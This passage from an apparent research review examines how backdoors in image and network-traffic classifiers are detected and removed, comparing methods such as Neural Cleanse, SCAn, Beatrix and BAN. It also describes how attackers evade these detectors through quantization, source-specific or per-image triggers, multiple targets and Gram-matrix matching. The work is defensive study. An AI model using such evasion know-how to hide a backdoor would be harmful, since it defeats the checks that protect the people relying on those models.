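The function $\phi$ converts the image and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's. With a different $\phi$, a large change to the pixels can be a small change to the converted image. For example, if $\phi$ converts the image to its frequencies, a faint wave across the whole image changes every pixel but only a few frequency values.

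The defender does not know the right $\phi$, so UNICORN trains two neural networks to act as $\phi$ and its inverse while it searches for the mask and pattern. The second network must approximately undo the first, and the altered image must look similar to the original. The mask must still be small, but it now applies to the converted image.

Such a flexible search could find changes that cause misclassification but are unrelated to the backdoor. UNICORN therefore also requires a small group of the altered image's activations, by default about 10% of the layer, to produce the target label when the remaining activations come from a different image.

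On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with eight kinds of attack, the triggers UNICORN recovered worked on 95.60% of images on average. The search can therefore find working triggers for patches, filters and warps, but this figure is not a detection rate. Neural Cleanse can also find working triggers for labels without a backdoor, and a more flexible search should find them more easily. Whether a recovered trigger is evidence of a backdoor therefore depends on the limits UNICORN sets, including its assumption that a small part of the activations determines the model's output.

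### A small patch that Neural Cleanse misses

Detection can also fail when the trigger stays the same. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, used the same white square of 3 by 3 pixels throughout and changed the precision of the network's weights. Companies often use quantization, which stores weights as 8-bit or 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, to save memory and computing time.

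| Task | Precision | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | Detects |
| CIFAR-10 | 8-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | Misses |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-bit | 52.7% | 91.0% | Misses |
| Traffic signs | 32-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | Detects |
| Traffic signs | 8-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | Misses |
| Traffic signs | 4-bit | 95.6% | 99.3% | Detects |

In the 8-bit networks the backdoor worked as well as before, so a small trigger still existed and the search failed to find it. On CIFAR-10 the recovered trigger had the same size, 27.9, for every label. Pandey and Ye attribute this to rounding, which creates flat regions and jumps in the loss. The identical sizes suggest that the search got no useful information about the labels from the network. A defender who has the original weights can avoid the problem by running Neural Cleanse before quantization,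 as Pandey and Ye recommend.

Even at full precision, the search on CIFAR-10 recovered a trigger of size 215.6 for the target label, although the real trigger covered nine pixels. The backdoor still stood out because the median size over all labels was 282.1, which gives an anomaly index of about 2.9. Pang and colleagues had recovered a trigger of size 5 for a similar square on the same dataset. Recovered sizes evidently depend heavily on the details of the search, so comparing them across studies can be misleading.

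Activation clustering missed the backdoor at every precision, including 32-bit. This is probably due more to the test than to the method. Pandey and Ye describe giving each defence the network and a clean dataset, which contains no poisoned examples to find. Activation clustering might have missed the backdoor even with the training data, since the attacker poisoned 10% of it and the method caught nothing at that rate in Tamang's tests on CIFAR-10.

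The study covers only one network per dataset, but it shows that a missed backdoor does not by itself mean the trigger was too large or too complex. To attribute a miss to the trigger's size or complexity, a researcher needs to show that the same search finds an ordinary patch in an otherwise similar network.

### Separating order from size

A test of order would need to compare two triggers that have the same size, spread and attack success rate, and differ only in whether their parts work alone. None of these studies makes that comparison. Scattering nine pixels changes the trigger's spread but not necessarily its order, because one pixel may be enough to activate the backdoor. In Pang and colleagues' tests, single-pixel triggers often had success rates above 95%.

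One of Veldanda and Garg's networks does have a joint condition, giving the target label only if an image contains both a yellow triangle and a red square. Unlearning barely affected this backdoor, reducing its success rate from 99.9% to 99.82% even with the target label supplied. This was unlearning's worst result in the study, and it fits the idea that joint conditions make a trigger harder to recover. Unlearning worked well on another network, where lipstick, eyebrows or sunglasses alone was enough to produce the target label. But that network classified faces rather than CIFAR-10 images, and its triggers differed in size and shape. A network in which either the triangle or the square was enough would have been a better comparison.

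The separate module in Pang and colleagues' tests may be another case. It seems to need the trigger almost exactly as the attacker designed it. Shrinking images slightly and enlarging them again lowered its success rate by 89.9 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for *BadNets*. If no part of the pattern works alone, this backdoor has a high order when the features are pixels. Neural Cleanse failed to find the real trigger, which had size 9, and instead recovered a change of size 35.2 that did not overlap with it. Pang and colleagues offer a different explanation for this failure, that the module leaves the original network intact. Testing a module that also responds to parts of the pattern could help distinguish the two explanations.

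## Experiments in which the trigger works only under further conditions

A large or scattered trigger usually works on any image. Source-specific triggers work only on images from chosen classes, and sample-specific triggers vary from one input to the next. In both cases the label depends on the trigger and the rest of the image together, so these backdoors are closer to high-order than large patches are. But they also violate Neural Cleanse's premise that one change works on nearly every input, so if a defence fails against them, either property could be the reason.

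### A trigger that works on one class

The trigger of an ordinary backdoor tends to work even on images from classes that the attacker did not poison. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained networks on traffic signs, with triggered images from only one class. The trigger still worked on 54.6% of images from all classes and on 98.7% of images that belonged to none of them. When the triggered images came from ten classes, it worked on 95.8% of images from all classes. These results make it more likely that Gu and colleagues' sticker also affected other signs. If it did, Chen and colleagues' success on the same attack is weak evidence about strictly source-specific backdoors.

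Tang and colleagues then trained networks to ignore the trigger outside the source class. In one case, the trigger worked on 98.0% of images from the source class and 4.7% of images from other classes. If the two features are the trigger and the class, and clean source images almost never get the target label, the joint effect on the success rate is about 0.93. A backdoor of order two would produce this effect, but a simple threshold can also look like a joint effect when measured by success rate.

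On a test set with equal numbers of images from every class except the target, this trigger would work on only about 7% of images, but Neural Cleanse's search requires 99%. So a small patch that works on every image may not exist.

Tang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on 1,376 such networks. The networks used each of the 43 traffic-sign labels as the target with 32 different triggers. Neural Cleanse flagged the target label in 89 networks (6.5%). It also flagged 3,096 of the labels without a backdoor (5.4%), so a flag gave almost no information about which label was the target.

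The researchers also tested ordinary backdoors. The table shows the share of clean labels each method flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the target labels. SCAn is the researchers' own method.

| Method | Traffic signs, any class | Traffic signs, one source class | CIFAR-10, any class | CIFAR-10, one source class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
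| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |

This comparison is better than those in the studies of size and shape, because the trigger can stay the same while the condition changes. But adding the condition both raises the order and removes the universal trigger. In a smaller experiment with five networks, the recovered trigger shrank as the real one worked on more of the images, and it became an outlier when the real one worked on about 50% of them. This suggests that the loss of a universal trigger is enough to explain why Neural Cleanse failed. A backdoor that needs two stickers but works on every class would better isolate the effect of order.

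Neural Cleanse could still search each source-target pair separately. Wang and colleagues suggested a way to reduce the number of searches, but Tang and colleagues argue that this shortcut can't be used because Neural Cleanse's detection rate is too low.

### Why the activations overlap

Activation clustering does not need a universal trigger, so it must fail for a different reason. With an ordinary backdoor, the trigger largely determines the activations. When Tang and colleagues plotted the activations, triggered images from two source classes partly mixed with each other but stayed apart from clean images of the target class. With a source-specific backdoor, the triggered images lay among those clean images.

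They argue that the network can no longer rely on the trigger alone and has to combine it with features of the source class. If earlier layers combine the two, the last hidden layer may represent a stop sign with a sticker much as it represents a real speed-limit sign.

The plot shows only the two directions in which the activations vary most, and the groups can still differ in others. Activation clustering's decision rule may also partly explain the result. Tang and colleagues judged the clusters by their silhouette scores, and *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that, with one network architecture, this rule missed more than half of the attacks even though the activations of poisoned and clean examples were clearly separated.

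### Measuring distance by ordinary variation

SCAn, short for Statistical Contamination Analyzer, uses the other classes to work out how much variation is normal. It assumes that the activations $r$ of an image in class $t$ are the sum of two parts:

$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon$$

The identity $\mu_t$ is the same for every image in the class. The variation $\varepsilon$ covers things like lighting and pose, and SCAn assumes that it follows the same normal distribution in every class. The covariance matrix of $\varepsilon$, written $S_\varepsilon$, describes how much the activations vary in each direction, and a small set of clean images is enough to estimate it.

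A poisoned class should contain two identities, $\mu_1$ for clean images and $\mu_2$ for poisoned ones. SCAn starts by dividing the class at random, estimates both identities, reassigns each image to the group that fits it better, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then measures how much better two identities fit than one:

$$J_t = \sum_{r} \Big[ (r-\mu_t)^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1} (r-\mu_t) - (r-\mu_{j})^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1} (r-\mu_{j}) \Big]$$

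Here $\mu_j$ is the identity of the group that contains $r$. Two identities usually fit somewhat better than one even in a clean class, so SCAn compares the values across classes using the median absolute deviation, as Neural Cleanse does with trigger sizes.

The procedure resembles k-means with two clusters, but $S_\varepsilon^{-1}$ changes how it measures distance. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.5 in another, and poisoned images are shifted by 2 in the second direction. Ordinary k-means would split the class along the first direction, because a shift of 2 is small compared with the variation there. Measured in standard deviations, the shift is 4, and with 10% poison the best split separates the poisoned images. Independent component analysis can also rescale directions, but activation clustering may already have discarded the useful one when it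 reduced the activations to ten numbers.

SCAn's results show that the two groups in these networks still had different averages. SCAn worked with clean data amounting to 0.3% of the dataset, and it tolerated poisoning of up to 17% of the images in the supposedly clean set. But it also needs triggered images, and someone who buys a finished network has none until they start to arrive. Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn needs about 50 triggered images to become reliable.

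### A different trigger for each image

Chen and colleagues contrasted backdoors, where the attacker fully controls the key, with adversarial examples, where the change is specific to an input or model. Sample-specific triggers fall between the two because the attacker controls them but must compute one for each image.

*BAN* (2024) describes the usual check, the cross-trigger test, which measures whether one image's trigger works on another. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) report this test for the networks they used in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*. On traffic signs, an image's own trigger worked 99.7% of the time, but the network still classified 96.1% of images correctly when they carried a trigger made for a different image. The attack needs both the pattern and the matching image, so if those are the features, this is a joint condition of order two.

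Their other sample-specific attack is a less convincing example of high order. Its triggers are faint noise that differs in every image but always encodes the same short text. The network could learn to detect a shared trace of that text, and the backdoor would then have order one in the activations, however much the pixels varied. *BAN* also mentions SSDT, a backdoor whose triggers vary by image and work only on chosen classes.

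Both attacks leave Neural Cleanse without a single trigger to recover, and both cause problems for SCAn. Ma and colleagues found that the first attack made the averages of clean and poisoned activations less distinct, and that about 60% of the features did not follow the normal distribution that SCAn assumes.

### Products of activations

Beatrix, the defence that Ma and colleagues propose, examines how activations vary together. A convolutional layer consists of channels, each of which applies one learned pattern detector at every position in the image. Let $v$ be a table of a layer's activations with one row per channel and one column per position. The Gram matrix is

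$$G = v v^\top$$

Each entry multiplies the activations of two channels at every position and adds up the results. Suppose one channel has activations 1, 1, 0, 0 at four positions. If a second channel has the same activations, their entry is 2. If the second has 0, 0, 1, 1 instead, the entry is 0, even though each channel's average is unchanged. The diagonal entries pair each channel with itself.

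Beatrix also uses higher powers:

$$G^p = \big(v^p (v^p)^\top\big)^{1/p}$$

The powers apply to each number separately and give strong activations more weight. If a channel has one activation of 3 and ten of 1, the 3 contributes 47% of the sum on the diagonal at $p=1$ and 99.8% at $p=4$. Ma and colleagues call the exponent $p$ the order, but each entry involves at most two channels at any $p$, so a larger $p$ does not detect combinations of three or more.

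To judge an image, Beatrix compares it with clean images of the class the network assigned to it. For every entry, it calculates the median and the median absolute deviation across those clean images, and accepts values within ten of these deviations of the median. An entry within this range scores 0. An entry above it scores $(s-\text{max})/\text{max}$, where $s$ is the entry and $\text{max}$ is the upper limit, and a similar formula covers entries below the range. The image's deviation score is the average over all entries and powers. The defender can set the threshold so that, for example, 95% of clean images pass.

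This score checks one entry at a time, so it would miss the poison in the earlier example of two neurons with equal averages, where every entry is 0 or 1 for both clean and poisoned images.

To find the target label, Beatrix splits each class into images that pass and images that do not, and measures the difference between the two groups with a test that does not assume normal distributions. It then searches for a class where this difference is unusually large.

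The table compares how well the methods identified target labels, using F1 scores calculated over labels rather than individual images. A method that flagged every label would score 4.5% on traffic signs and 18.2% on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Traffic signs, fixed trigger | Traffic signs, varying trigger | CIFAR-10, fixed trigger | CIFAR-10, varying trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 75.4% | 12.4% | 66.7% | 30.8% |
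| Activation clustering | 92.5% | 11.1% | 79.1% | 42.1% |
| SCAn | 96.2% | 36.9% | 91.4% | 47.1% |
| Beatrix | 96.8% | 91.1% | 92.7% | 90.9% |

On traffic signs with varying triggers, Neural Cleanse missed most of the target labels, flagging only 8 of 43. Activation clustering flagged 32 of the 43, but it also wrongly flagged about 500 of the 1,806 clean labels. The CIFAR-10 results for varying triggers come from only ten networks.

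Beatrix's advantage comes partly from its final test, not only from products of channels. When Ma and colleagues kept the Gram matrices but replaced this test with one that assumes normal distributions, the F1 score on CIFAR-10 dropped from 90.9% to 15.4%. They did not report results using only the diagonal entries of the matrices, which would show how much the pairs of different channels contribute.

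Beatrix needs only a few clean images, 30 per class in the main tests and as few as 8 in another. An attacker can evade it by training the network to make the Gram matrices of poisoned and clean images similar, but this also lowers accuracy on clean images. In the strongest such attack that still left a usable backdoor on CIFAR-10, Beatrix caught 40.5% of triggered images with 5% false alarms, and clean accuracy fell to 69.5%.

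### A single targeted image

A sample-targeted backdoor makes the network misclassify one or a few particular images, with nothing added to them. In *CLEAR*, Zhu, Ning and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on networks with such backdoors, using CIFAR-10, photographs of cars and a subset of ImageNet. It detected none of them, and the patterns it recovered resembled those from clean networks.

CLEAR, their own method, looks for small "pockets" in activation space, where the network assigns the wrong label to a point surrounded by points of another class. For each pair of classes, it starts with the activations of five clean images from one class and adjusts them by gradient descent. The five points must keep their label and stay close to their average, and the average must get the other label. If more than half of the searches succeed, CLEAR reports a backdoor.

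It detected 87.1% to 100% of the backdoored networks on CIFAR-10 and the car photographs, depending on the attack and the type of training, and 60% to 95% on ImageNet. These figures do not include false alarms on clean networks, which matter because a flexible search might also find pockets there.

We can infer little about order from Neural Cleanse's failure here, because there is no reusable trigger to find. CLEAR's search finds misclassified points near the targeted image's activations, so the network does not seem to require an exact match, even though one could describe the image as a joint condition on all of its pixels.

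### Any trigger or all of them

Several triggers in one network can form an OR backdoor, which any one of them activates, or an AND backdoor, which requires all of them. Suppose the score for the target label rises from 0 to 1 when the backdoor activates. With two stickers, the OR rule gives each sticker an effect of 1 and the pair a joint effect of −1. Despite this joint effect, the order is still one, because a single sticker is enough. The AND rule has order two, as in the earlier examples.

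Combining triggers with OR should not make a backdoor harder for Neural Cleanse to detect if all the triggers have the same target, because the search needs to find only one of them. Detection becomes harder when the triggers have different targets. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) points out that most detectors for trained classifiers still flag a network only when one class is a significant outlier.

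Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, put ten triggers in one CIFAR-10 network, each on its own share of the poisoned images. Neural Cleanse and three other detectors performed well when all ten triggers had the same target class. Their detection AUC fell by nearly 50% when the target was the next class after the image's own, and by about 40% when the targets were random. The spread of targets probably caused these drops, since the triggers were the same each time.

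*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* gave each trigger its own target and never put two triggers on the same training image, so these are also separate backdoors of the OR kind. The table shows the average attack success rate after each defence removed the examples it flagged and the researchers retrained the network.

| Data | Triggers in the network | No defence | Neural Cleanse | Activation clustering |
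|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One of seven | 79.2% | 55.6% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | All seven | 81.1% | 81.1% | 83.2% |
| Traffic signs | One of six | 74.4% | 9.7% | 59.5% |
| Traffic signs | All six | 89.2% | 89.2% | 88.8% |

With all the triggers present, Neural Cleanse's results are identical to those without a defence, so it apparently removed nothing. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* attributes this to the median being lower when many labels have backdoors. That is plausible for CIFAR-10, where seven of ten classes were targets. It is less convincing for traffic signs, where only six of 43 classes were targets and Wang and colleagues had detected backdoors with up to eight. The two studies used different triggers and networks, so something other than the median may have contributed.

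The single-pixel trigger worked on only 1.0% of traffic signs when it was the only trigger in the training data, but on 93.1% when the training data also contained the other triggers. The researchers suggest that another trigger in the same corner led the network to attend to that area. The triggers interact during training, but once the network has learned the backdoor, the pixel works without the others, so its order is still one.

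Beatrix also has trouble when every class is a target, because no class is then an outlier. Ma and colleagues found that the difference between the two groups of images was still larger for most target classes than for clean classes in other networks. A defender could use this, but would need clean classes from another network for comparison.

There is much less evidence on AND backdoors, which should activate only when all their triggers are present. Li and colleagues combined four triggers in the same image, but two of them still worked alone at the end of training, so this was not a strict AND. A photo filter alone worked on 52.9% of images and a slight warp alone on 21.4%. The researchers ran the detectors only on networks with separate triggers.

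Ma and colleagues tested a closer match to a high-order backdoor, a CIFAR-10 network that classifies a mixture of an airplane and a car as a bird. An image of either object alone keeps its correct label, so the backdoor has order two if the features are objects. Their detector, Beatrix, caught 92.1% of the mixed images with 5% false alarms, but they did not report results for Neural Cleanse or activation clustering. A patch that triggered this backdoor on every image might have to contain both objects, which could make it too large for Neural Cleanse to flag.

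## Measurements of where the backdoor sits in the network

Neural Cleanse's pruning step, FeatureRE and many later repairs work only if a backdoor occupies a small part of the network. Such a localised backdoor works through a few neurons that each respond strongly to the trigger. A backdoor can instead be directional or joint. A directional backdoor shifts many neurons by a small amount each, always in the same proportions, like the 100 neurons in the earlier example. A joint backdoor leaves every neuron's average unchanged and changes only which neurons are active together, as in the two-neuron example where activation clustering missed the poison.

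A localised backdoor also has a direction, which points along a few neurons. The important questions are whether a few neurons account for most of the backdoor's effect and, if not, whether a single direction does.

### Neurons with two peaks

*Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) examines the weighted sum each neuron computes before applying its non-linear function. Over many clean images, these values roughly follow a bell curve. In a typical backdoor neuron, the values for poisoned images form a second bell curve some distance from the first, while in other neurons the two curves nearly coincide.

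The researchers turned this into two scores. The first, for a defender who has the poisoned training set, is the differential entropy of each neuron's values after they are rescaled to a variance of 1. Differential entropy measures uncertainty. At a fixed variance, it is highest for a normal distribution, and a second peak lowers it. For example, if 10% of the images are poisoned and a neuron's values have a mean of 0 on clean images and 6 on poisoned ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, the entropy after rescaling is about 1.02, compared with 1.42 for a normal distribution.

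The other score needs only the finished network and some clean images. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store the mean and variance of each neuron's values from training. If the training data contained poison, so do these stored figures. The score compares them with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on clean images, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two normal distributions:

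$$D = \ln\frac{\sigma_{\text{stored}}}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \mu_{\text{stored}})^2}{2\,\sigma_{\text{stored}}^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

The score is 0 when the figures agree and 0.38 for the neuron in the example. If the poison instead raises the neuron's activation by half a standard deviation, the score is only 0.0013. Both scores can therefore detect a localised backdoor but would probably miss a directional one.

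Zheng and colleagues pruned every neuron whose score was more than three standard deviations above its layer's average on CIFAR-10, or more than four on Tiny-ImageNet. Whatever the distribution of scores, these thresholds can remove at most 10% of a layer's neurons on CIFAR-10 and 6% on Tiny-ImageNet.

Pruning usually disabled the backdoor in tests on ResNet-18, a standard image network, with 10% of the training data poisoned. On CIFAR-10, seven attacks had success rates between 93.9% and 100% before pruning. Pruning by entropy lowered these rates to at most 8.9%, and pruning by divergence lowered them to at most 7.0%. Accuracy fell by less than 0.9 percentage points. On Tiny-ImageNet, six of the seven attacks fell to 1.6% or less. The seventh, which used reflections as triggers, still worked on 17% to 24% of images. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the two curves lie closer together for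 this attack.

The attacks that pruning removed include WaNet, an image warp whose success rate on Tiny-ImageNet fell from 99.98% to 0.02% or less. Yet the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes such warps as spread over many layers and not localised in individual neurons. The two accounts are compatible if the backdoor uses a few neurons in each of several layers. A trigger's spread over the image is a poor guide to its spread over neurons. *CatchBackdoor* (2021) also found that a trigger's size and location had little effect on activation values.

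### Traces in the weights

Some attackers try to hide a backdoor by making the trigger invisible or by making poisoned activations resemble clean ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested whether such backdoors still leave traces in the weights. They measured how strongly each neuron responds to the trigger, a quantity known as the trigger-activated change:

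$$\mathrm{TAC}_k = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \lVert a_k(\tilde{x}) - a_k(x) \rVert$$

Here $a_k$ is the output of neuron $k$, $x$ is a clean image and $\tilde{x}$ is the same image with the trigger. In a late layer of 512 neurons, some neurons in backdoored networks had much higher values than any in a clean network. For each of ten attacks, the researchers found a cut-off such that pruning the neurons above it stopped the backdoor and kept accuracy high. This is evidence that the backdoor is localised, but a defender could not do the same, because computing the measure and choosing the cut-off both require the trigger.

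They also tried repairs that do not require the trigger. The table gives attack success rates for eight of their twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. The most effective repair, FT-SAM, retrains the network on clean data in a way that shrinks unusually large weights.

| Attack | What it hides | Before | Average after four pruning methods | Average after five fine-tuning methods | After FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
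| *BadNets* patch | Nothing | 100% | 33.9% | 29.8% | 2.8% |
| Blended picture | Nothing | 100% | 39.7% | 62.0% | 1.7% |
| WaNet warp | Trigger | 99.4% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Bpp, a slight loss of colour depth | Trigger | 99.9% | 7.4% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Input-aware, a different trigger for each image | Trigger | 97.1% | 0.8% | 4.5% | 2.9% |
| SSDT, source-specific and sample-specific | Activations | 90.3% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
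| Adap-Blend | Activations | 99.7% | 66.1% | 33.3% | 22.4% |
| Narcissus, a clean-label attack | Changed labels | 99.6% | 84.5% | 64.2% | 24.0% |

The invisible triggers were easier to remove than the visible patch. Xu and colleagues suggest that a faint change to the image must produce a strong response inside the network to have any effect.

SSDT is the closest of these to a high-order backdoor. One pruning method that uses only the weights and no data lowered SSDT's success rate to 1.2%. A backdoor that depends on a joint condition in the input is therefore not necessarily spread widely through the network. But ordinary retraining on clean images also removed SSDT, so it may simply be fragile.

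Finding the right neurons without the trigger is much harder than these averages suggest. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, tested five methods for identifying backdoor neurons and found that their choices often disagreed with the activation changes the trigger actually caused. On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning left the patch backdoor working on 100% of images but cut the Trojan Attack to 2.1%. Pruning neurons sensitive to noise cut the patch backdoor to 2.7% but left the Trojan Attack at 100%.

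### Adding noise to the neurons

*BAN* avoids ranking neurons. It changes all of them slightly and observes which label the errors favour. A neuron with weights $w$ and constant $b$ then computes

$$\phi\big((1+\delta)\,w \cdot a + (1+\xi)\,b\big)$$

where $a$ is the previous layer's output and $\delta$ and $\xi$ are limited to a small range. The noise is adversarial, meaning that gradient descent chooses it to cause as many errors on clean images as possible. In a clean network the errors spread over many labels. In a backdoored one they tend to collect at the target label, because the backdoor offers an easy way to get there. Where Neural Cleanse alters the image, *BAN* alters the weights.

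The results varied between runs, so *BAN* adds a second step. It learns a mask $m$ over the last features before the classification layer $B$ by solving

$$\min_m \; \ell\big(y,\, B(m\,a)\big) - \ell\big(y,\, B((1-m)\,a)\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $a$ now stands for those features. The mask should keep the features that support correct answers and leave out those that mislead. *BAN* then runs the noisy network on the left-out features alone, which should strengthen the backdoor's pull, and reports a backdoor if one label attracts most of the errors.

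Comparing masks for different attacks gave an unexpected result.

| Attack | Share of features in the mask | Loss from these features | Loss from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | 28% | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Blended picture | 25% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| WaNet | 90% | 0.06 | 2.34 |
| Input-aware | 96% | 0.03 | 2.25 |
| Bpp | 87% | 0.09 | 2.80 |

For the patch, the features outside the mask still classified clean images well, so the mask had not isolated a group of backdoor features. *BAN* concludes that the simplest backdoor is less prominent in feature space than the advanced ones. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because guessing evenly among ten labels gives a loss of 2.30. The features outside the mask for WaNet and the input-aware attack may therefore carry little information instead of pointing to the target.

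The patch's weak result here also seems to conflict with its high trigger-activated changes. This is probably because the mask is learned from clean images, which don't activate neurons that respond only to the patch.

This weakness affected BTI-DBF, an earlier inversion method that also separates features with a mask but does not penalise the mask's size, so the mask can grow until it covers almost everything. BTI-DBF detected only 5 of 20 networks with the patch and none of 20 with the blended picture. Adding a size penalty raised these counts to 18 and 20 respectively.

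The table compares this improved version with *BAN* and older methods on CIFAR-10. Each figure is the share of 60 networks (20 for each of three architectures) that the method correctly classified as backdoored or clean.

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | Improved BTI-DBF | *BAN* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 83% | 67% | 85% | 100% |
| *BadNets* patch | 93% | 77% | 82% | 88% | 98% |
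| Blended picture | 98% | 80% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| WaNet | 57% | 78% | 92% | 80% | 98% |
| Input-aware | 0% | 62% | 73% | 90% | 98% |
| Bpp | 15% | 55% | 67% | 83% | 97% |
| Average | 61% | 73% | 79% | 86% | 97% |

Neural Cleanse did better than FeatureRE and UNICORN on the patch and blended-picture triggers, even though the blended picture covers the whole image. It failed completely on the input-aware attack, as expected of a method that needs one trigger to work on every image. On SSDT, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN each detected none of 20 networks, while *BAN* and the improved BTI-DBF detected all 20. *BAN* can detect these networks because it does not need a single trigger that works on every image.

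*BAN* is also fast, because it does not search label by label. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it took 56 seconds, compared with 77 for BTI-DBF and 298 for FeatureRE. With the larger DenseNet-121, it took 134 seconds, compared with 6,054 for FeatureRE. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it took 19 minutes, compared with 97 for BTI-DBF.

### One direction through many neurons

*Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) reports that a trigger moves the activations of different images in a similar direction. A researcher who knows the trigger can estimate this direction by averaging the difference between triggered and clean activations.

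Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tested whether such a direction actually causes the backdoor's effect. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a list of activations for each patch, plus a summary list from which it reads its answer. Every layer reads from these lists and adds to them. A feature in such a list need not correspond to any single neuron, so individual neurons are a poor unit of analysis. The researchers removed the trigger's direction $r$, scaled to length 1, from each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the lists:

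$$W_{\text{new}} = W - r r^\top W$$

After this change, the layers can no longer write anything along $r$. Across 33 backdoored networks, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Only the blended-picture attack on CIFAR-100 survived. Adding the direction to the activations of clean images made the networks assign the target label to 93.7% of those images.

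In the example of 100 neurons, if the trigger raises every neuron by 0.5, removing its direction means subtracting the average of all 100 activations from each one. This eliminates the trigger's shift entirely but typically changes clean activations by only about 0.1. Pruning half of the neurons would destroy half of the layer and still leave half of the shift in place.

Warps and other faint triggers also reached the summary list in earlier layers than patches and blended pictures did. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that the network can detect a faint, widespread change in each small region of the image separately, while a fixed picture requires a different detector in each position. They used this difference to look for backdoors in the weights, without any images. The method easily detected WaNet and Bpp but failed on patch triggers, the opposite of Neural Cleanse.

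A defender without the trigger can still estimate a direction. Iwahana and colleagues calculate the smallest fixed shift $s$ of the last hidden layer that gives every clean image the label $k$:

$$\min_s \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad (w_k - w_j)^\top (a_i + s) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j \neq k$$

Here $a_i$ is the list of activations for image $i$, $w_j$ holds the last layer's weights for label $j$, and the constants are omitted. This applies Neural Cleanse's search to activations instead of pixels. The problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum. The tests covered six attacks on three datasets, including a warp and triggers that vary by image. In all 18 networks, the target label needed the smallest shift. On CIFAR-10, this shift also closely matched the trigger's average effect on the neurons. Retraining the network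 to resist the shift lowered the average attack success rate to 2.4% on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

### A direction that outlasts the trigger

In their 2026 study of alternative triggers, Abad and colleagues estimated the trigger's direction in the same way for ordinary image networks and then moved the activations of 100 clean images along it. Moving them 60% as far as the trigger would have raised the average probability of the target label from about 7% to 90%, and moving them the full distance raised it to nearly 100%.

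Next, they searched for small changes to each image that produce the target label and move the activations along this direction. On CIFAR-10, after *BAN*'s repair, the original triggers worked on 9% to 21% of images and the new changes on 74% to 87%. After another repair, which trains the network to imitate a clean one, the original triggers worked on 8% to 10% and the new changes on 63% to 85%. Training the network to resist the new changes did not help much. For three of the four attacks, a new search still succeeded on more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

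Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs break the link with the known trigger but leave the backdoor's direction usable. The evidence is weaker than these rates suggest. Their search rewards movement along the direction, so such movement is expected. Even a search without this reward has to raise the target label's score, which the trigger's direction also does, so some overlap would occur without a backdoor. The study also did not run the new search on clean networks, which have weak spots of their own.

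Karayalçin and colleagues provide a partial check by comparing directions layer by layer. For WaNet and Bpp, small changes to clean images that produced the target label had a direction similar to the trigger's in the middle layers. For the patch, the similarity appeared only in the final layers, where almost any image with that label would show it. Small changes may therefore reactivate some backdoors but produce the target label without reactivating others.

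### Strong paths in network traffic data

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, traced a backdoor from the input through the network. Their classifier labels records of network traffic as harmless or malicious from 121 numerical features. For any one record, many neurons output zero, and the rest form active paths from the features to the output. Along these paths the network is a simple weighted sum, so the contribution of feature $j$ to the score is its value times its slope:

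$$\phi_j = \beta_j x_j$$

The method takes the records that the network labelled harmless, clusters them by these contributions, and checks which features differ most between clusters. Høyheim and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data, using an unusual value of one feature as the trigger. One of the two main clusters contained only records with that value. The researchers then deleted the weights that connect the feature to the first hidden layer along paths typical of this cluster, and did not retrain the network.

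| Trigger | Malicious records recognised, without trigger | With trigger | After removal, without trigger | After removal, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 91.3% | 5.2% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Two features | 90.9% | 0.0% | 90.9% | 90.5% |

When the trigger used two features, the clusters were less distinct and each feature contributed less. Høyheim and colleagues think this means the method may be less robust against triggers with several parts. This result does not establish an effect of order, because the trigger always set both features together, and either might have worked alone.

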